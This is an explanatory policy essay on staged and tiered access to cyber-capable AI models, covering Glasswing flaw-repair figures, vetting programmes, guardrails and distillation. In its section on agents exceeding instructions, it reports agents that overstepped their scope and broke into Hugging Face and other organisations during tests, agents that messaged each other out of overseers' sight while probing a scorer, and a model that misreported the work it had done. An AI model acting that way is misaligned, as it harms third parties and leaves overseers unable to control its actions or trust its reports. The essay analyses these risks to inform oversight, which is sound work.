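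Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source code before releasing it in February. If finding flaws were enough to justify restriction, Anthropic should have restricted Opus 4.6 as well. But Cheng and colleagues explained that Anthropic worried more about the new model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Its case for restriction therefore depends on that ability, and is weaker for restricting people who could already build such attacks.

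### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

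Amazon Web Services (AWS) also sold access, but only to organisations on an allow-list, and its staff would contact those organisations directly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) says that open-source maintainers and companies critical to the internet got priority. Partners initially had to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic relaxed that condition in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

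On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic and, for most of them, could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also joined, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic estimated at the time that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so even the enlarged programme reached only a tiny fraction of them.

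In August Anthropic began serving more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can prompt the model directly and steer it. Business customers can instead submit their own code to a scanner that runs Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a verification programme to which any security team can apply. In November it introduced Mythos 5.2, which costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price. Anthropic still limits the model to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

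In April 2026, some people outside the approved organisations used Mythos Preview without authorisation. Such a breach does less damage with an API than with downloaded weights, because the provider can close the account. But each organisation that joins adds employees, contractors and passwords through which an outsider might get in, so expanding a programme makes it more useful but harder to secure. Anthropic made the organisations that joined in June meet its security requirements before they received access.

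### How many flaws they found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of 22 May, says the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 400 such flaws among 2,000 bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its browser Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

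Open-source software fared worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects with the model and found 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, the people who look after each project, and they had repaired 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write repairs.

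Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the open-source figures since April. The table combines numbers from The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

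| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws in open-source software | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The November figures give a repair rate of 0.6%, which understates maintainers' work because nobody had checked or reported most of the candidates. A fairer calculation uses Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Garrity counted 5,276 flaws in the ledger after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Anthropic had reported all but 193 to maintainers, who had repaired 217, or about 4% of those reported.

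Even this figure is probably too low. Garrity has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of repairs in the ledger, and Anthropic said in May that it misses repairs that maintainers don't announce. But Anthropic also said then that the count was low because maintainers were still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw. That no longer explains the low count for flaws it reported in the spring.

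The partners' own results are larger and harder to interpret. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that they found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. More than 33,000 flaws were high or critical, a count that includes Anthropic's open-source findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports over 9,300 repairs, with data from only 33 organisations. Fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many flaws they had repaired, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, so the repair rate of about 7% that these figures imply means little.

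Business customers of Anthropic's scanning tool repaired more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic attributed this to the advantage that companies repairing their own code have over volunteers who receive reports from outside. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, so much of this defensive work did not need a restricted model.

### What a lead is worth

The value of a head start depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Suppose they know of 1,000 flaws and fix half of those remaining every two months. They have 500 left after two months and 250 after four. If attackers then obtain a model as capable as the defenders', they can exploit 250 of the original flaws instead of 1,000.

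The general formula is

flaws left = 1,000 × (1/2)^(*L*/*H*),

where *L* is the lead in months and *H* is the time it takes defenders to fix half of what remains.

| Time to fix half | Left after a 2-month lead | Left after a 4-month lead | Left after a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 500 | 250 | 88 |
| 4 months | 707 | 500 | 297 |
| 6 months | 794 | 630 | 445 |

Doubling the repair time leaves as many flaws as halving the lead, but does more harm because each remaining flaw stays open longer after the attackers arrive. A count of "flaw-months", one for each month that one flaw stays open to attack, includes this extra harm. The total is the number of flaws left when the attackers arrive, multiplied by the repair time *H* and divided by 0.693. Defenders who fix half the flaws every two months face about 2,900 flaw-months with no lead and 720 with a four-month lead. Defenders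 who take four months to fix half face about 2,900 even with a four-month lead, because the lead only offsets their slower repairs.

Flaws that attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. If "typically" means that half take longer, about 400 of the 1,000 flaws would still be unpatched after a four-month lead. If an attacker gains unauthorised access after one month, the lead over that attacker ends with 707 flaws unpatched, even at the faster rate of repair.

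In one respect, the example understates the problem for defenders, because it counts only flaws they already know about. An attacker with a similar model can look for others. Hackaday reports that in October OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel and produced 948 working attacks that give a local user full control, at about $1,279 each. A hacking contest has historically paid $20,000 for one such attack. During the ten-day run, other contributors fixed a little over 100 different flaws of the same kind.

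It also treats all flaws as equal, although one flaw in a hospital's patient records matters more than 50 in an abandoned game. A programme that uses its lead to protect the most important software can do more good than the count suggests. This is the best reason for Glasswing's choice of partners. But much of the internet also depends on the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned, so the slow repairs to them remain a serious weakness.

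### The charges of hype and favouritism

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the education company DeepLearning.AI compared the launch to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and said both had elements of a publicity stunt, though the caution might be justified. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, the programmer Willison (2026) sided with Anthropic on the day of the announcement.

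AISI's tests answer part of Schneier's criticism, but AISI and Schneier can both be right because they were addressing different tasks. AISI tested long attacks, where Mythos Preview did improve on earlier models. Schneier was writing about finding flaws, where Fort's results give him some support.

Anthropic can reasonably withhold details, because publishing an unrepaired flaw shows attackers where to look. It does publish a hash for each finding in its ledger, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's description. Once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't been altered. A match proves that the finding existed when Anthropic recorded it, but not that the flaw was serious.

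Garrity raises a better question about accuracy, since Anthropic's rate of "true positives" rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Much of the answer is in the glossary that Anthropic (2026) publishes with the figures. The rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. A high rate can therefore occur alongside a good deal of wasted work, and it is little evidence of the accuracy of findings that no firm has reviewed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By November, he and his colleagues had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low-severity flaws.

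Garrity also thinks the danger is overstated, because he knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws. His employer sells information about which flaws attackers use, which gives it a reason to stress that most flaws do not matter. The low number could mean that attackers had no use for these flaws, or equally that defenders found and repaired them in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody reported, and those attacks are the hardest to observe.

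The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Their smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic selects participants by how many people an attack would harm, which is sensible for a short head start but favours large companies almost by definition. The June expansion and the later programme, which accepts applications from small hospitals and individual researchers, reduce this favouritism. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be ideal for running this work, but as of October the company was still deciding who gets in, together with the US government for the most sensitive access.

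### What a developer can know at launch

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model's skill in attacking software came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. A developer that trains a model to program better can therefore make it better at attacking software without intending to, and will find out only if it tests for that skill. Test results also depend on the tools and instructions given to the model. A poor result may mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers failed to bring it out, so tests show only the minimum an agent can do.

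No developer will ever know everything an agent can do. If that were reason enough to restrict access, it would justify keeping every model in its first stage forever. Advocates of staged release therefore have to specify what developers should learn from each stage and what result would end it.

Anthropic said it would make models of this class generally available once it had safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. On 2 June it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards that were strong and precise enough, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it published its safety report on Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use. Fable 5 avoided the need for precision by blocking all dual-use cyber work, including work for honest purposes. Anthropic thus met its condition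 by accepting a cruder guardrail, although the condition had seemed to require a technical advance. Outsiders can't predict how long a stage will last when the developer both sets the condition for ending it and judges whether that condition has been met.

Still, Anthropic did learn something from Glasswing that it could not have learned from laboratory tests. In April the company had already listed sorting reports and automating repairs among the subjects for future recommendations. Within weeks the programme showed that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. Anthropic shifted its support towards that work, and in August it announced a fund of $35 million in usage credits for repairing open-source software. It would have learned the same thing from a general release, but attackers would have been searching for the same flaws.

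Underestimating a model's risks can also do more harm than overestimating them. If a developer overestimates the risks, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-2, honest customers wait some months for nothing. If it underestimates them, the harm may be permanent, so uncertainty matters more when the developer is less able to correct its mistake.

### How far a release can be undone

A provider can withdraw a model from its API, which it can't do once the weights are published. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off and later restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Opponents of staging can reasonably argue that a provider able to withdraw a model overnight doesn't need to start with 50 customers.

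Withdrawing a model prevents only further use of it. Someone who has spent a week using it to find flaws in a hospital's software still has the list of flaws, and someone who has obtained a working attack can still sell it. Withdrawal also doesn't recover stolen records. To prevent these harms by withdrawing the model, the provider would have to notice the misuse first.

Withdrawal also becomes more disruptive as more people depend on the model. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption when Mythos 5 became unavailable, even though only a small group was using it. A company with a million customers will hesitate longer to shut down their work over a suspicion. A provider that starts small can stop early without much loss. The premise is therefore much stronger for weights than for APIs, but it still supports a short first stage for capabilities that could do serious harm within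 days.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

The danger can also come from agents themselves, though the arguments above assume that it comes from people. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an evaluation of cyber skills broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents which OpenAI believed it had isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

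Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Three Anthropic models also broke into real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

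OpenAI's next model weakens the objection that a test of hacking is a special case. On that view, an agent told to break into simulated systems may break into a real one by extending that task, which tells us little about an agent that prepares invoices. But GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose model. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it in late September. Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling the user what kind of work it had done. The second fault makes the first more serious, since a user who gets a misleading account of the work may not notice that the agent has overstepped.

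OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after establishing stronger safeguards. Bloomberg describes improvements in office documents, efficiency and professional benchmarks, which don't show how much better the model follows its instructions. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access, which limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do.

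### Why vetting customers does not solve this

Vetting establishes who a customer is and what they intend, so it does not prevent harm from an agent that exceeds its instructions. Suppose a bank asks an agent to test one of the bank's servers, and the agent goes on to break into a supplier's network. The bank would have passed any check, but the supplier would still have been harmed. In the Hugging Face incident, the user was OpenAI, which knew more about the agents than any customer could.

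Vetting may increase this hazard. Providers remove some guardrails for approved customers, and the most trusted customers use agents on systems such as power grids and banking networks, where an error does more damage than it would in a hobbyist's project.

Staged release can still reduce the hazard if the stages limit the agent as well as the customer. A provider could first let an agent act only inside an isolated workspace, then allow outside actions with approval for each one, and finally grant standing permission. It could also cap how many agents run at once. Toh and Jain's levels of autonomy suggest a similar approach. Starting with a small group of users also helps somewhat, because fewer agents cause fewer accidents, but so would any small group, vetted or not.

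*Scoop*, an Axios report by Mills (2026) published on 24 November, suggested that some models might never pass the first stage. Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some wanted to reserve future models for use inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

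The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the report is poor evidence of how common these views are. But neither company disputes the account in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models.

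The remark suits a company that earns money by releasing models, because it makes withholding them seem less useful, but it is correct about agents that overstep. Mills attributes the Hugging Face attack to unreleased models, so even a total ban on customer access would not have prevented it. Keeping a model internal does stop criminals from renting it and reduces the number of places where an agent can go wrong. But it also leaves the developer as the only party able to notice when an agent does go wrong, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

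## Tiered access for vetted users

Tiered access lets a provider decide which requests to allow for each customer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) presents this as a way to handle dual-use requests, such as a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. A provider with one setting for all customers has to help both the programmer who will fix the flaws and the criminal who will exploit them, or refuse both. With tiers, it can help only the programmer, if it can tell the two apart.

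How much vetting achieves depends on how often the provider misjudges people. Suppose 10,000 people want help building working exploits, and 100 of them are criminals. Helping everyone does more good than harm only if the average criminal does less than 99 times as much harm as the average honest user does good. Now suppose a check admits 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals. That leaves 8,910 honest users and five criminals, so the break-even figure rises from 99 to 1,782. The check also turns away 990 honest people. These rates are invented, and no provider has published its real ones.

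### An application, step by step

A large retailer's red team, employees who test the company's defences by attacking them, might want Claude to help write exploits. Anthropic's guardrails block this for ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December 2026, describes what the retailer has to do to get this help.

An administrator of the retailer's account applies for the whole company. Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document, sometimes with a live selfie, and for the company's legal name, address and registration number. These details show that the applicant exists and that Anthropic can trace the applicant, but they don't show what the applicant intends.

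The retailer then has to prove that it does this kind of work. It can submit the cybersecurity section of its annual report, a current security certificate, or evidence that for at least a year it has paid outsiders to report flaws. It names the team and its leader, and adds professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. It also confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, so Anthropic in effect approves the team but leaves approval of the targets to the retailer.

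Much of the rest consists of promises. The retailer attests that its testers work on devices it controls, that it restricts outgoing network connections and that it has checked the testers' backgrounds. Customers of OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* similarly "represent and warrant" facts about their participation. A dishonest applicant can easily sign such a statement, but the signature gives the provider clear grounds for closing the account and a named company to hold responsible.

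To secure their accounts, the testers need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, which a fake login page cannot copy. The retailer also attests that it replaces its API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days.

After approval, the administrator still has to assign the access to a separate workspace and add only members of the team named in the application, up to 75 people. Administrators count towards the limit, and if the retailer exceeds it, every workspace loses the access until the number falls. The rest of the staff keep the ordinary guardrails.

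Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI launched its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cyber work. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* describes three ways to get access. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could ask an OpenAI representative to admit a whole team, and researchers who needed the most permissive models could apply for an invite-only tier.

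On 14 April OpenAI added more access tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused less security work and could examine compiled programs without their source code. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria" for admission and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves.

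GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test of skill. OpenAI compared the levels of access using a flaw that was already public. GPT-5.5 on its ordinary setting refused to build a working exploit. With trusted access, it built one, along with a vulnerable test server to run it on. When asked to try the exploit on a live machine, GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber helped.

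OpenAI released a stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June (Axios, *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, 2026). On 10 August it reorganised access into two tiers under Daybreak, its suite of security products. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without the automated checks that block cyber requests. Daybreak Red offered models trained specially for cyber work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

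On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, first to selected Red customers, and opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. OpenAI therefore also stages releases within a tier, leaving most Red customers one generation behind the selected group. It rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cyber capability, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had already used the new model to write the 948 working Linux attacks mentioned earlier, and 588 of the flaws behind them were previously unknown, according to CNA. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set, as a precaution against the agent itself overstepping it.

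The table shows what each tier offered at the end of November, according to OpenAI.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
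| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard guardrails | Standard guardrails | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

On the GPT-6.2 models, only Red reduces refusals. Blue is still the recommended tier for most defenders, but it now eases the guardrails only on older or smaller models. If OpenAI keeps to this pattern, Blue will become less useful with each new generation.

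The criteria are also less objective than those OpenAI promised in April. OpenAI now considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion favours a company that protects thousands of customers over one that protects only itself, and applicants cannot easily predict how a reviewer will judge them on it.

### What the completion rates measure

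With the August launch, OpenAI published an internal test of how often its models respond to advanced cyber requests, such as those that involve bypassing a login or combining exploits. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests on its own and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

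A completion rate is the share of requests a model answers, regardless of whether the answers work or who is asking. One sample request was for code to bypass a computer's protection of stored passwords, without specifying whose computer it was. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue. A completion rate of 95.0% spares an authorised tester many interruptions, but a criminal using the tester's account would get the same help.

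Blue barely changed the result because it removes the automated checks that can block a request from outside GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the training that leads the model itself to decline. The model by itself declined about 98% of the test requests, and removing the checks would let through only five more requests out of 1,000. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to decline less often, which is why its compliance rate is so much higher.

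Blue is also meant for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins, while the test consists of requests that go beyond that work. OpenAI gave no comparable rates for Blue's intended work, so the 2.0% does not show that Blue is useless. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained about persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber.

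The more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on only some tests. It did better on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. But GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue performed best within the usual limit of 300 turns on ExploitBench, which leaves more of the target's protections switched on. GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored lower at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter. GPT-5.6 Sol's low completion rate thus reflects its refusals more than any lack of skill, and a customer who moved from Blue to Red mainly gained a model that refused less.

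### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2 and to vetted customers as Claude Mythos 5.2. The public version has guardrails that block or limit its help in areas such as cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic has moved the boundary between the two since June. Fable 5 passed flagged cyber and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new version could look for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Anthropic drew the same distinction over Mythos Preview, when it worried more about complete attacks than about finding flaws.

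Because the model is the same, a customer without approval loses little outside the restricted subjects. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's guardrails intervened. For cyber work, where the gap would presumably be much larger, it reports only Mythos's scores.

One weakness of the pairing is that the user has the abilities of Mythos if Fable's guardrails fail. OpenAI's separate cyber models give some protection against this, because a user who got past the outside checks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, would still face a model that declines most advanced requests. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ExploitBench show that it has much of the cyber models' skill, so the protection depends on how well its trained refusals hold.

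Anthropic used to offer one level of reduced guardrails to vetted defenders. Since 6 October it has offered three, and members of Project Glasswing have been moving to the highest. The table gives the terms as of early December, according to Anthropic.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
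| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, so even users in the lowest tier can work with Anthropic's strongest model, though under tighter guardrails. OpenAI, by contrast, does not loosen the guardrails on its newest models for Blue customers. No tier permits extortion, the mass destruction of data, or denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

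Approval for cyber work does not lift the guardrails on biology. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development at the end of August, and Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a separate programme it was developing with the US government. Anthropic says that by late November life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through what is now the Life Sciences Verification Program.

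OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Relying on institutions makes more sense in biology than in software security because laboratories already vet and supervise their researchers, while many capable security researchers work alone.

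### Hard cases

Max Justicz, who co-founded a robotics startup and looks for software flaws as a hobby, is close to an independent researcher. He joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence, according to Fernholz in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* He then gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked it to find others at least as serious. Within two hours it found one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu. He reported it, and the Debian Project, which maintains the code, fixed it.

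A rule that admitted only companies would have excluded him. But the licence showed only who he was, so a criminal with a genuine licence could have passed the same check. The check might still deter a criminal who does not want OpenAI to know his name.

Justicz also complained that OpenAI had recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so he has no obvious way to get fewer refusals on the GPT-6.2 models. At Anthropic he could apply for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2, but he could not apply for the tier that allows exploit development. Both companies let individuals use their models to defend systems but not to practise attacks, however skilled they are. The limit is easy to enforce because an organisation has a registration number, colleagues and a reputation to lose. It most affects researchers who have to build an exploit before a software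 maker will believe them.

A hospital outside the United States does plainly defensive work, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, but the hospital may still be turned down for reasons it can't change. In October, the considerations for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included the legal environment in which an organisation operates, the risk that others could divert the capability, and the risk that somebody could compel access to it. Anthropic named no countries, so the hospital can't tell in advance whether its own is a problem.

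Even an approved hospital could lose access through a change in American policy, regardless of its own conduct. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 banned foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A hospital would therefore benefit from keeping a second tool that does not depend on the same provider.

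Hospitals often lack their own security staff and hire outside firms. If an approved firm could resell its access, hundreds of customers could use the model without being vetted by the provider. OpenAI prohibits this under ordinary Daybreak approval and refers such firms to a separate partner programme. In that programme, only the partner has access to the model, and customers benefit from the work done with it, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco.

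Anthropic distinguishes between a service and a product. In a managed service, a firm's staff use Claude and send the customer a finished report. In a "constrained product", customers use software the firm has built on Claude, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both, though only Defense Access covers constrained products. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

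These rules let the hospital benefit from a restricted model without applying for it. They also shift part of the vetting to the firm, which has to make sure that the hospital owns the systems it wants tested. And they give approved firms a sales advantage. Elisity, a network security company, advertises that it is a verified participant in Anthropic's programme, which an equally skilled rival still waiting for approval cannot do.

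Someone who steals an approved account gets its access without being vetted, so both programmes include rules on logins and keys. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts, which means a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered in advance, so a stolen API key would not work from anywhere else.

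Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys shortens the time a stolen key is useful. A key stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average, which is still long enough to find flaws in somebody's software and keep a list of them. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even in its lowest tier, and it recommends a system that gives software temporary credentials instead. None of these measures stops an employee who misuses an account from an approved machine. The seat limits reduce the number of employees who could do this, but the provider has to detect any misuse that still occurs.

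### Applicants, approvals and waiting times

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many people apply to its cyber programme, how many it approves or why it rejects the rest. In April OpenAI said it was expanding to "thousands of verified individual defenders and hundreds of teams". In November, Fernholz reported, it was still speaking of thousands of participants. Since "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, these statements do not show whether the programme has grown.

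The waiting times in the table are Anthropic's targets, and it has not published actual averages. In October it aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December it had set a shorter target for Defense Access and a longer one for Red Team Access, where it acknowledged that high demand was causing delays. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while waiting, so the delay affects only the riskier work.

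A two-week wait for access is tolerable for most purposes, but it uses up roughly an eighth of a four-month lead over attackers. An organisation that discovers a break-in cannot wait that long, so it would have to apply in advance. Small organisations are less likely to think of applying early.

Approval rates would help outsiders judge the programmes, but only together with the reasons for refusal. A provider that approves 95% of applicants may have well-qualified applicants or careless reviewers. Approval rates by country, size and type of organisation would at least show whether foreign hospitals and independent researchers gain access as often as large American companies.

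### Distillation

Identity checks also protect providers from competitors. A company can send a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The company gets some of the rival's abilities without paying for the research behind them. CNA reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distill its models.

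Suppose a company needs a million answers and can collect 1,000 a day from one account without attracting attention. With 100 accounts, it would finish in ten days. If opening an account takes only an email address, 100 accounts cost almost nothing. If each account requires a genuine identity document and a live selfie, the company has to recruit 100 people, and the provider can look for links between them.

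There is also a safety argument for preventing distillation. If a company distilled GPT-6 Cyber and published the resulting weights, people whom OpenAI had refused could use many of the same skills without guardrails. But most of what a competitor wants from a general model, such as good answers about programming or office work, is available through ordinary accounts, so checking only the people who want help with exploits does little to protect it. A provider that demanded identity documents for everyday programming would therefore need a different justification from the one OpenAI and Anthropic give for their cyber tiers.

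Some rules serve both purposes. When Anthropic bars a security firm's customers from seeing the model's raw output, it prevents strangers from steering the model and from collecting its answers to train another model.

Vetting can also give a provider information about its competitors. To use Claude in a managed service for customers, a security firm has to tell Anthropic how the service runs, who operates the model and what the customers receive. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. The firm has to trust Anthropic's reviewers not to share what they learn with the people who develop that product. An independent reviewer with no competing product could check the same facts.

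## Usage monitoring

Usage monitoring is the provider's analysis of customers' requests and agent actions to detect misuse, as it happens or afterwards. Providers need it because they vet customers before granting access, so vetting can't reveal that an approved tester has since started attacking strangers, or that a thief has copied the tester's API key.

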